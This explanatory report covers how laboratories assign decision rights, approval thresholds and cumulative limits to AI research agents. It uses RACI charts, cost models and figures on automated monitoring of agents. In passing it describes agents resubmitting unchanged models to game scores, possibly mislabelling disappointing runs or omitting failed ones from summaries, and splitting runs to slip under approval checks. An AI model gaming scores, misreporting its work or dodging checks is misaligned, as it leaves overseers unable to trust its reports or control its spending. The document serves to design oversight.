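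*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that human accountability alone can't govern an economy with billions of AI agents, so the law also needs a way to act against the agents themselves. By analogy, it says that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable. But the analogy assumes that a penalty can influence an agent as it can influence an employee, which is the point in dispute. The proposal also requires the law to identify separate agents with stable, coherent goals. It may prove important for agents that trade with strangers online, but in a laboratory, someone nearby chose to run the agent and can switch it off.

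In the matrix, an agent can have the authority to decide something, up to a limit, without being marked A (accountable) for it. A laboratory can let an agent choose a training method while the research lead answers for the choice, just as a manager answers for choices she leaves to junior staff. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* quotes a rule from a 1970s IBM manual that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be accountable. This doesn't follow, since a person can be accountable for a decision the computer makes.

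### What the agent column stands for

"Agent" at the top of a column could mean a model version, a configured deployment or a single running copy.

A model version is too broad to be a column in a RACI chart. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents and the monitor ran on the same model version, so a single column would give the proposer and the approver the same letters.

A single running copy is too narrow a unit for a column in the chart, because nobody could maintain a column for each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents. The logs still need to identify individual copies, because if one deletes a shared dataset, investigators need to know which one and on whose authority it acted. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for identifying them, including digital identities that others can verify and identifiers that distinguish separate conversations with the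 same model, but describes these proposals as too new to judge.

A column for an AI agent should usually represent a configured deployment, meaning a model version with its instructions, tools and permissions. The sycophancy project could have one column for its research agents and another for a code monitor, even if both use the same model. Every copy of a deployment would have the same RACI letters.

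An engineer can replace a deployment's model or rewrite its instructions without changing its name, so a stable name doesn't show that the agent is unchanged. After such a change, the evidence that justified the agent's RACI roles may no longer apply, and anyone investigating an earlier mistake may find that the configuration behind it is gone.

### Charts that mark software as accountable

Some designers assign the accountable role to software anyway. Neam's *RACI*, a chapter in the documentation of a system for coordinating AI agents, always assigns it to the orchestrator, the program that gives the other agents their tasks. In its example, specialist agents are responsible for the seven tasks in building a model to predict which customers will leave a shop, and the orchestrator is accountable for all seven.

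The orchestrator checks each agent's output against preset quality standards. If the output fails, the orchestrator can request another attempt, reassign the task to a different agent or, after repeated failures, pass it to a person. It also logs who did what. These tasks correspond to ratification and some of the monitoring in Fama and Jensen's scheme, but they don't include being accountable to anyone.

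The chapter opens with an engineer who gets an alert at 2:47 a.m. because a renamed data column has caused the model to return invalid results for 12% of customers. She could see from the log that the orchestrator approved the deployment, without having to ask three colleagues. Someone would still have to explain why the checks missed the fault and decide what to change, but the chart has no human column for that person.

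Neam also reports that when the developers removed the RACI rules in a test, their traceability score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, while the prediction model's accuracy stayed the same. These are the project's own figures from five runs, and because the rules generate the records, removing them was almost certain to reduce traceability. The test supports keeping records, but it does not show whether the orchestrator is accountable in Bovens's sense.

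Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, are more sparing with the letter. They designed a system of AI agents around a program that approves or refuses short-term loans, and demonstrated it in a simulated bank. Three rows of their chart show how they divided the roles:

| Activity | Business manager | Data scientist | Customer | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new version of the loan program | A, R | C | | C |
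| Decide an individual loan | A | | C | R |
| Create work tickets | C | C | I | A, R |

The middle row is a good model for research agents because the software makes the decision and a named role answers for it. In the demonstration, a data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code to the program because it reduces credit losses. But ZIP code is closely linked to local income, so it can introduce bias. After a customer complains, the ethics manager has the ZIP code removed. The business manager would answer for the loan decision even though the data scientist made the change. This is reasonable because the business manager also approves new versions.

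The ticket row is less convincing. If the software never creates a ticket for the customer's complaint, the ethics manager may not hear of it, and no human in that row is marked accountable (A). Perhaps the A means only that the software needs no approval to create tickets. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta call the chart illustrative, and their five scripted scenarios don't test what happens when a ticket is missing.

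Managers and AI specialists are also divided, though less than the headline numbers suggest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, produced with Boston Consulting Group, asked an expert panel whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches, and 69% agreed while 25% disagreed. Those who agreed did not necessarily think that agents themselves should be accountable. Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere, whom the article cites as a supporter of new approaches, notes that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argues that agents need explicit rules about which decisions they may make and when to escalate, whereas managers of people can rely on shared judgement.

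On the other side, Ben Dias of the airline group IAG says that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai thinks that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable human. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF says that software cannot be accountable. The panellists mostly differ over how much management has to change, and several on both sides expect people to answer for what agents do. Ganesh's and Shah's views are also compatible, because a laboratory can write explicit rules for its agents and still name an accountable person in every row.

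### People who answer for what they cannot control

Putting a human name in the A cell can fail in the opposite way, when the person has no real influence over the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

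*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts RACI charts, which assign responsibility by role, with methods that assign it by cause. The causal methods set conditions on both control and knowledge. Negligence requires that the person caused the damage and was in a position to foresee and avoid it. Deliberate wrongdoing requires that the person chose freely and knew the relevant facts.

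Suppose an engineer is accountable for small training runs, and at 3 a.m. an agent launches one that fills the shared storage and ruins another team's work. If she had no warning and couldn't limit the agent's storage, she meets neither condition for negligence, but the chart still lists her as accountable. If she ignored two earlier alerts and could have set a limit, it is fair to hold her accountable.

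Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, warn employers against using human reviewers as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. A reviewer needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training, and the authority to reject or correct the output. Their paper is conceptual and has no field data, but this list is a sensible minimum. Employers can easily grant the authority without allowing enough time. If agents submit 60 code changes a day and an engineer has two hours to review them, she has two minutes for each. Koch and Wellbrock's responsibility chart has no column for agents. It makes the business owner accountable for monitoring quality, for example, and the security owner accountable for permissions.

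A person can have control without reviewing everything. Peter Steinberger, one of the four programmers in the study by Ververs and colleagues, wrote that he no longer read most of his agents' code but still kept track of how the system fitted together. An accountable owner in a laboratory could likewise answer for the agents' instructions, their limits and the checks on a sample of their work, without reviewing each run in advance. *No One to Blame* (2026) draws on a definition that allows this, in which people can be accountable for one aspect of an AI system or for all of it. The team that trained the underlying model might answer for its flaws, while the engineer answers for how she set it up.

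The owner also has to be able to stop the agents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that governance specialists fear agents that keep giving themselves new tasks when no clear human owner can switch them off. The specialists also note that organisations find it hard to oversee every agent, even though regulators want to hold deploying organisations responsible for their agents.

### The letters in the example project

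Here is one way to fill in the cells for the invented sycophancy project. "Research agents" means the configured deployment. R covers both preparing a decision and carrying it out.

| | Decision | Head of research | Research lead | Research engineer | Research agents | Computing manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the question and evaluation | I | A, R | C | C | |
| 2 | Pick a training method | | A | C | R | |
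| 3 | Change the evaluation | I | A, R | C | C | |
| 4 | Add a source of training data | | I | A | R | |
| 5 | Merge code into the shared codebase | | | A | R | I |
| 6 | Launch a run of up to 500 GPU-hours | | | A | R | I |
| 7 | Launch a run above 500 GPU-hours | A | C | C | R | C |
| 8 | Leave a run out of the analysis | | A | R | C | |
| 9 | Accept a conclusion | I | A, R | C | C | |
| 10 | Stop the project | I | A, R | C | C | I |
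| 11 | Share the result outside the team | A | R | C | | |

The agents have the R in row 2 because, in the study by Chen and colleagues, methods that agents chose worked about as well as researchers' ideas, and because a poor choice wastes only a few runs. The lead still has the A, since she can reject a method or tell the agents to look elsewhere. Some laboratories would keep this row for people.

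Row 3 is harder. The agents may be the first to notice that a test question is ambiguous, which is a good reason to consult them. But the evaluation scores their methods, so they shouldn't be able to change it. Row 8 involves the same conflict. An agent may know better than anyone that a run crashed because of a faulty machine, but it could also describe a disappointing run as faulty. The agent therefore reports the problem, and the engineer checks the logs before she removes the run.

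In row 5, the engineer has to read each change before it reaches other teams, or have enough good tests to make that unnecessary. An agent can help with the review. The surveyed developers were evenly split on who should review changes, but most wanted a person to make the final judgement. If the engineer has only two minutes per change, the laboratory should slow the agents down or give her help before putting her name in the cell.

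A moral crumple zone is most likely in row 6, because the agents may launch dozens of runs while the engineer is asleep. It is fair to hold her accountable (A) only if she can pause the agents, can edit their instructions and gets a readable list of what they ran. If only the computing manager can stop a run, the laboratory should give the engineer that power too or assign the A to him.

Row 9 covers accepting the conclusion, so the agents don't get an R, even though they may well write the first draft. The lead should have time to repeat part of the analysis herself, because a convincing draft is weak evidence that the finding is true.

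The agents have an R for both small and large runs, but they can start a 50 GPU-hour run on their own and need the head of research's approval for a 2,000 GPU-hour run. The letters don't show that difference, so those cells also need GPU-hour limits.

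## Setting the limits within which an agent may decide

The line of 500 GPU-hours between small and large runs in the sycophancy project is an approval threshold, the size or kind of decision above which an agent needs someone else's approval. A laboratory can set its thresholds by habit or by estimating roughly where a person's review becomes worthwhile.

### What to measure

Purchasing limits are usually set in money. San José State University's *CSU Delegation of Authority [DOA] Standard*, for example, gives authority over amounts of $5,000,001 and above to people who oversee the whole campus, such as the chief financial officer. Dollar limits work well because the buyer knows the price before signing and can add separate orders together.

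Computing time on different machines can also be measured in a common unit. ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on shared computers, awards most of it in credits. *Credit Exchange and Calculator* values a credit at about one hour on one processor core or 1 GB of storage, and a GPU-hour uses more credits. *Use credits* lists three tiers, with thresholds of 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits, and a fourth tier with no credit figure. Larger requests get more scrutiny. *Allocations Process* describes merit reviews for them, and researchers can apply for the top tier only twice a year.

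Cost is a poor measure of some research decisions. An agent can read a benchmark's test questions for almost no money, but doing so could invalidate the whole project. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks of agents' actions, also mentions counting the database rows an action touches and its outside recipients. Both are easy to count, but a thousand rows of public text matter less than one row of someone's medical records, so a laboratory has to specify the kind of data as well as the amount. For shared code, which other teams use the file matters more than how many lines change.

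*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines limits on size and kind in one rule. An agent consults a person when its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. The agent doesn't always have to stop work when it reaches a limit. In *Insuring Every Action*, an agent that isn't allowed to change certain data can show the change it would have made.

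### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) sort decisions before setting any limits. Their June briefing for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. It rates each decision on ambiguity (how clearly the data determines the answer) and risk (how bad a mistake would be, including how hard it would be to reverse). The examples are from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

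| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Approach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate | Select customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Manage | Let an agent upgrade a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable | Generate ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | Lead | Balance demand and capacity in the network |

The briefing also divides each decision into three components. Framing defines the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the chosen option. Learning means monitoring the outcome, making sure someone answers for it, and updating the system. People and AI share these differently in each type:

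- **Routine:** People set the frame in advance. AI does the acting and learning, while a human process owner watches for patterns.
- **Consequential:** The frame includes the company's risk tolerance and guardrails. People monitor the acting and handle exceptions, and a human risk owner has the authority to change the AI.
- **Exploratory:** People and AI work out the frame together. People monitor the acting, and the person or team using the AI does the learning.
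- **Strategic:** Human executives own the framing and learning, and AI supports the acting.

At One New Zealand, one agent turns marketers' requests into database queries, which has cut the time to select an audience by 60%. Marketing teams still review the selection before they launch a campaign, although they may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it. Other agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in the company's app. Leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that rule to decide which interactions need a person. They also try new agents on small groups before expanding their use. Fifteen agents analyse network data and others coordinate them, but people make the trade-offs between reliability, cost and customer experience.

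Every agent has a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes and learning. For example, the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader in the AI and data team developed it and managed it day to day. In a RACI chart, the officer would be accountable (A) and the finance leader responsible (R).

The rule about prices is the most useful part for a laboratory, because the leaders started from an outcome they wouldn't accept and worked back to the permissions. The rest is harder to turn into limits. "Acting" includes recommending an option, authorising it and executing it, so an agent that proposes a training run and an agent that approves its own run would both be acting. Fama and Jensen's four steps separate proposing from approving. The briefing also doesn't define the boundary between low and high risk.

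Sebastian and colleagues drew the framework from interviews and didn't compare outcomes at companies that sort their decisions this way with outcomes at companies that don't. One New Zealand also approved some of the material about itself. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise* describes a continuing project and acknowledges that evidence on how to divide decision rights between agents and people is limited.

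Most decisions in the sycophancy project fit the four types fairly well. A small training run is routine, a large one is consequential, picking a training method is exploratory, and changing the evaluation is strategic. The scoring script is harder to classify, because writing one line of it looks routine but can be a strategic decision.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple model can give a rough figure for the threshold. It is an illustration, not an established standard. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in a fraction *p* of its decisions, and each error causes a loss *L*. A reviewer catches a fraction *q* of the errors, and each review costs *c*. Without review, the expected loss per decision is *p* × *L*. With review it falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, but the laboratory also pays *c*. Review is therefore worth its cost when

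*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, or *L* > *c* / (*p* × *q*)

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs $150 of her time, the threshold is 150 / (0.05 × 0.6) = $5,000. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold rises to $25,000.

*L* is the loss from an error, not the price of the work. The two are equal if a faulty training run is worthless and does no other harm. If a faulty run still provides half its intended value, an error in a $10,000 run loses $5,000. If a faulty run could also delete another team's data, the limit on its price should be much lower.

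Published models give similar rules. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of escalating and *L* is the cost of an error. This is the rule above with a perfect reviewer (*q* = 1). *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a fallible senior one. Near the end of the task, the junior should escalate if its chance of success is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is now the chance that the senior gets the task right. Handing over a task therefore makes sense only if the senior is more reliable than the junior. A reviewer, by contrast, can help by spotting some of the agent's errors even if she is no better than the agent at the whole task.

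Reviewers also reject good proposals. Let *f* be the chance that a reviewer does this and *G* the value lost when she does. Review is then worth its cost when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

If she rejects 5% of good proposals and each is worth $1,000, the two thresholds rise from $5,000 to about $6,600 and from $25,000 to about $33,000. The effect is larger if big proposals are also more valuable. If rejecting a good proposal always costs a fifth as much as accepting a bad one, the threshold is about $7,300 for the agent with a 5% error rate. For the agent with a 1% error rate, review isn't worthwhile at any size, because the reviewer's wrong rejections cost more than the errors she catches. This assumes her rejection is final. If the agent can answer her objection and resubmit the proposal an hour later, *G* is much smaller.

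Below the threshold, a laboratory might still want to review some decisions, because errors can spread through later actions that nobody reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that the harm per action rises with the share of actions the agent takes alone. In the book's example, for an agent whose basic harm per action is a third of the review cost, the total cost is lowest when people review about a fifth of the actions. If a review costs $150, the total is about $111 per action, compared with $114 for no review and $150 for reviewing everything. Since this saves only about $3 per action over no review, a better reason to check a sample is that it helps the laboratory estimate the agent's error rate.

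### Where the threshold goes wrong

Any number in the formula can be misleading. For example, the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions for which they had human answers, such as loan approvals and content moderation. Most of the models overestimated their accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against an actual 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another. Training one model to calculate the costs made it follow the escalation rule almost perfectly when the prompt included the accuracy. Without it, the model was right only about 84% of the time. Models can apparently be taught to calculate costs more easily than to estimate their own accuracy. The best current models are stronger than these and may judge their accuracy better, but a laboratory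 shouldn't assume so.

The catch rate *q* can fall as the number of reviews grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, after which her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the exact figures mean little. But fatigue could have a large effect on a threshold. If *q* falls from 60% to 20% in the example above, the threshold rises from $5,000 to $15,000. A laboratory whose reviewers are overloaded might do better to add reviewers than to let its agents make bigger decisions alone.

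The loss *L* is often unknown in research. A wasted training run has a price, but a false conclusion about sycophancy might cause no loss if everyone ignores it, or a large one if a developer releases a model because of it. Bowkis and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which undetected research errors persuade a developer that a dangerous AI system is safe. They also argue that training agents to win human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice, which would also lower *q*. If *L* could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to millions of dollars, the formula can't provide a useful threshold. For decisions such as changing the evaluation or accepting a conclusion, it is more sensible not to let agents decide alone.

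The formula also treats each decision separately, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and so do different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models had more correlated errors.

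Suppose agents launch 100 runs at $4,900 each, and each run has a 5% chance of being worthless. The expected loss is $24,500 whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the actual loss will probably be near that figure. If all the runs use the same script and only a fault in the script can spoil them, there is a 5% chance of losing the whole $490,000. Checking the script once would save an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × $490,000 = $14,700, and the check would cost $150. Runs that share a script should therefore count as one decision when the laboratory applies the threshold.

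### Cumulative limits

With an approval threshold of $5,000, agents can launch 200 runs at $4,900 each and spend $980,000 without any approval. If the errors are independent, reviewing each run still isn't worthwhile by the formula, since the reviews would cost $30,000 and save an expected $29,400. But nobody has decided that the project is worth almost a million dollars. Even if every run were flawless, the head of research might have preferred to spend the money on something else. The remedy is a cumulative limit, which caps the total spent through decisions that each fall below the approval threshold.

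Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. In one day it makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. If the software checks only individual purchases, it can't detect the violation, however accurate those checks are.

The paper also describes a related failure, in which a check happens before the amount is final. An insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses. The first document lists $210,000, so the case passes, and a later document adds $75,000 without triggering another check. A research agent could avoid a check in the same way by launching a 450 GPU-hour run and then extending it by 300 hours. The limit on a run should therefore include any extensions and restarts.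 The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either failure happens.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate the problem on a larger scale. Fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. The agents usually buy at different times, but a price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. In all 300 simulated runs, every order was within the individual limit, yet the fleet exceeded the company's limit, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but a fleet of a thousand reached 48 times that limit. Much of this growth occurred because the company's tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents rose. A company that adds agents without reviewing its individual limits would have the same problem.

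A shared budget kept the total loss within the $250,000 limit at every size. Before each order, the software added a cautious estimate of the unrecoverable loss to a running total and blocked the order if the total would exceed the limit. Stopping the agents after losses appeared worked less well. When the losses were observed late, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

The shared budget also had a drawback. It allowed all the ordinary orders before the price alert but only 14% of those in the rush, and afterwards ordinary work had to wait for a new budget. Giving each group of agents its own share helped, because no group could then use up the whole budget. The budget also depended on good estimates. When the simulated alert made losses harder to recover than the software assumed, the total exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. A laboratory can budget computing time, which it can measure exactly,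 more easily than the harm from a leaked dataset.

Computing clusters already have suitable limits. SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, part of the documentation for the Slurm scheduling software, distinguishes a cap on the resources a group's jobs use at once from a cap on the total minutes they use. The first cap can't replace the second, because an agent restricted to 100 GPUs at once could still use 72,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. A reply in SchedMD's *Apply user resource throttling limits to all users*, a support discussion, explains that a group limit applies to the combined use of an account and everyone under it. If the limit is 9,600 processor-minutes and two users take 4,800 each, nothing remains for the others. Agents need a shared limit of this kind, because a separate allowance for every copy would let them get more computing time by starting more copies.

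Cumulative limits are useful for more than spending. Scoring a model once does no harm, but in the study by Chen and colleagues, some agents resubmitted unchanged models hoping for a luckier score. If an ineffective method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, 20 independent attempts give it a 64% chance of passing at least once. A cap on attempts keeps that chance down, even when each attempt costs almost nothing.

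### Limits in the example project

If the invented laboratory values a GPU-hour at $10, including the delay to other teams that want the machine, the 500 GPU-hour threshold is worth $5,000. This matches the limit the formula gives for an agent with a 5% error rate. The table shows one possible set of limits and adds a row for scoring, which the earlier list of decisions left out.

| | Decision | Agents may decide alone | Cumulative limit | Who can approve more |
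|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pick a training method | Any method that uses approved data | 50 methods | Research lead |
| 4 | Add a source of training data | Sources on an approved list, never benchmark questions | 10 sources | Research engineer |
| 5 | Merge code into the shared codebase | Nothing | 20 proposed changes a day | Research engineer |
| 6 | Launch a run of up to 500 GPU-hours | Any such run, counting extensions and restarts | 5,000 GPU-hours a week and 20,000 for the project | Head of research |
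| 7 | Launch a run above 500 GPU-hours | Nothing | Set with each approval | Head of research |
| 12 | Score a trained model | One score per model | 200 scores | Research lead |

The agents may not decide anything alone in the remaining rows, including changing the evaluation, accepting a conclusion and sharing results outside the team. All cumulative limits apply to the agents as a group.

The weekly limit in row 6, unlike the limit per run, is based on how much the head of research could bear to lose if a shared fault spoiled every run before anyone noticed. She settles on $50,000, or 5,000 GPU-hours. If the agents launch runs of 490 GPU-hours, the tenth brings the week's total to 4,900, and the eleventh needs her approval. When the project reaches its own limit of 20,000 GPU-hours, after at least four weeks, she must consider whether the work deserves more money.

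The limit in row 5 protects the reviewer's time instead of the budget. If the engineer has two hours a day for reviews, 20 changes leave her six minutes for each. That may be enough for small changes with good tests, but she should lower the limit if it isn't.

The agents could easily spend a week's computing time on new methods and have none left to repeat a promising result. The lead could reserve 1,000 of the 5,000 GPU-hours for repeat runs, much as the groups of agents in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation had their own parts of the budget. ACCESS spreads out its awards more simply, releasing half of a project's credits at the start and half later. If the agents reach the limit on a Friday night, they can still analyse finished runs and prepare proposals for Monday, but they can't launch anything else until the head of research approves more time or the new week begins.

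## Formal approval and actual control

When the agents in the sycophancy project use up their weekly computing time, the matrix requires them to ask the head of research for more. Suppose she receives a tidy summary with a confident forecast and approves the request in two minutes because she cannot tell whether the runs are worthwhile. She has formal authority, the right to decide under the matrix, but the agents have real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

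### Why an uninformed approver agrees

The two terms come from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. Both are people, such as a chief executive and a division manager. They can choose among at least three projects, which look identical until someone investigates, and some projects are so bad that neither party would choose one blindly. The principal's investigation succeeds with probability *E* and the agent's with probability *e*. A successful investigation reveals what every project is worth, and a failed one reveals nothing. This gives three possible outcomes:

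- With probability *E*, the principal is informed and picks her favourite project, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent is informed. He recommends his own favourite, and she approves it.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

The agent has real authority in the second case. If a busy head of research has *E* = 0.1 and her research agents, after days on the problem, have *e* = 0.9, the agents have real authority 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The head of research makes an informed choice 10% of the time and nothing happens in the other 9%, but the matrix would list her as the approver in every case.

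Approving a proposal she can't judge is still sensible in the model, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the two parties' interests are sufficiently aligned. If the principal's best project is worth *B* to her, the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is above 0 and at most 1. Before the cost of her investigation, she can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If *B* is $100,000 and *α* is 0.8, this comes to $74,800. Raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.5 increases it to $86,000, so the extra investigation is worthwhile only if it costs less than $11,200. If *α* were 0.95, the same investigation would gain her only $5,800. The more closely the agent's interests match hers, the less reason she has to check, so even a conscientious manager can approve almost everything.

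The result changes if the agent's preferred proposal could seriously harm the principal. Suppose 90% of proposals gain her $10,000 each and the other 10% lose her $100,000 each. Approving proposals without checking them loses an average of $1,000 per proposal, so an uninformed principal should reject them all. The agent then has no real authority, but his research is wasted whenever she can't check it.

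A veto can be useful even to a principal who can't judge the whole proposal, if the agent can provide what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, meaning evidence that she can verify at no cost. In one of their examples, one of the possible projects is harmful, and the principal withholds approval until the agent proves that he isn't proposing that one. The research engineer could similarly refuse any new training data until the agents supply a search for overlaps with the test questions, which she can rerun herself.

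The model applies to AI agents with some changes. The human agent has private reasons for preferring a project, such as perks or a chance to show off his ability. An AI agent has no career to advance, but its training may lead it to favour proposals that score well on a benchmark over proposals that answer the question. The principal in the model also knows how closely the agent's interests match its own, whereas a laboratory can only estimate this. If the laboratory overestimates the match, its head of research will keep approving harmful proposals for what look like good reasons.

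Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give a subordinate more real authority. The superior may have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Adding superiors can have the same effect, because each gets only part of the benefit of investigating, and intervening is harder if they all have to agree. Superiors also have less control when they get involved late. Outside examiners who took no interest in a thesis before it was finished usually have to accept it, and a head of research who first sees a project when its report is ready is in much the same position.

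A subordinate may also withhold information that would help his superior overrule him. He gains from informing her only if the project she prefers is good enough for him. An AI agent asking for approval often writes the summary that the approver reads. If the summary omits three failed runs, even by accident, the approver has less control. The approver therefore needs some evidence from another source, such as the computing system's record of every run.

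### How authority affects a person's effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that has both an AI system and a human employee. The AI now finds the principal's best project with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee chooses how much effort to spend, which determines his probability *e* of finding a project. The principal decides in advance whether the AI or the employee gets the final decision. If the one with authority finds nothing, the other's recommendation is adopted.

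The employee works less when the AI has the final decision, because his work matters only when the AI fails. He also works less as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". In their simplest numerical version, his effort is 1 − *E* if the AI decides and 1 − *Eβ* if he decides, where *β* is the value to him of the AI's choice as a fraction of the value of his own favourite. If *β* is 0.5, the results are:

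| AI finds the best project | Employee's effort if he decides | Employee's effort if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 60% | 20% |
| 90% of the time | 55% | 10% |

This seems to be a good argument for leaving the final decision to a person, but it depends on *β*. If the employee is as happy with the AI's choice as with his own, *β* is 1 and his effort is the same in both columns. A research lead who only wants a good training method, and expects the agents to find one, gets little extra motivation from being the named approver.

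A better AI can even leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the AI has the final decision and the employee's favourite project is worth 80% of the best one. In this version, he always investigates when there is no AI, so the organisation gets 80% of the best possible value. An AI that succeeds half the time cuts his effort to 50%, so in a quarter of cases neither finds anything, and the organisation gets 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 70%. The AI improves on having no AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

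Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that needs human effort may prefer to give people authority, invest less in the AI's reliability, or even use an AI biased against the employee's interests so that he works to avoid its choices. A laboratory is unlikely to make its research agents worse on purpose. The paper is also purely theoretical, and in its model the employee gains nothing from effort except a better project, whereas a real reviewer may also care about her reputation or find the work interesting. The prediction that people check less as AI improves is still plausible enough for a laboratory to test on its own reviewers.

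### How much people can review

According to Mint, software checks every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform before the action takes effect, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a person.

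People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts by this route, although staff also direct the agents and read some of their work. The blocking rate could be low because the agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or because the monitor misses a lot. The published figures don't include an estimate of what it misses, so the reason is unclear.

People could not approve every action at this scale. Approving even 0.1% of a billion monthly decisions would mean a million approvals a month. At two minutes each, these would take about 33,000 hours, or around 210 people working full time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, puts Anthropic's staff at more than 3,500, so the company could in principle assign 6% of them to approvals full time. But each would have to make about 240 decisions a day, and would rarely understand a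 training run in the two minutes available to approve it.

The people who choose the monitor's rules and decide which cases it escalates therefore have the real authority over most actions. A matrix for such a system should show that software approves individual actions, since listing an engineer as the approver of each one would be false. It should also name the person who is accountable for the monitor's rules.

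Reading the output is also a problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the workforce study mentioned earlier, describe human attention as the bottleneck on what agents can produce. They estimated how long an employee would need to read everything that his or her agents write in a week, at 250 words per minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

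| Department | Reading time for one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who did nothing but read for 40 of them would get through about 9% of the output. That is close to the *E* = 0.1 in the example above, but the share she reads is not the same thing as *E*. Much of the output is routine, and she can learn more from a good summary or a well-chosen test than from thousands of lines of logs. But checking an experiment takes much more than reading text at 250 words per minute.

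Agents also use people's attention poorly. In Hochstein's account, one engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Some staff have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. This probably saves a lot of time, but it gives the sorting agent real authority over what people see. If it ranks a change to the evaluation below a routine request for storage, the research lead may never see the change. Somebody should check a sample of the requests it ranks low.

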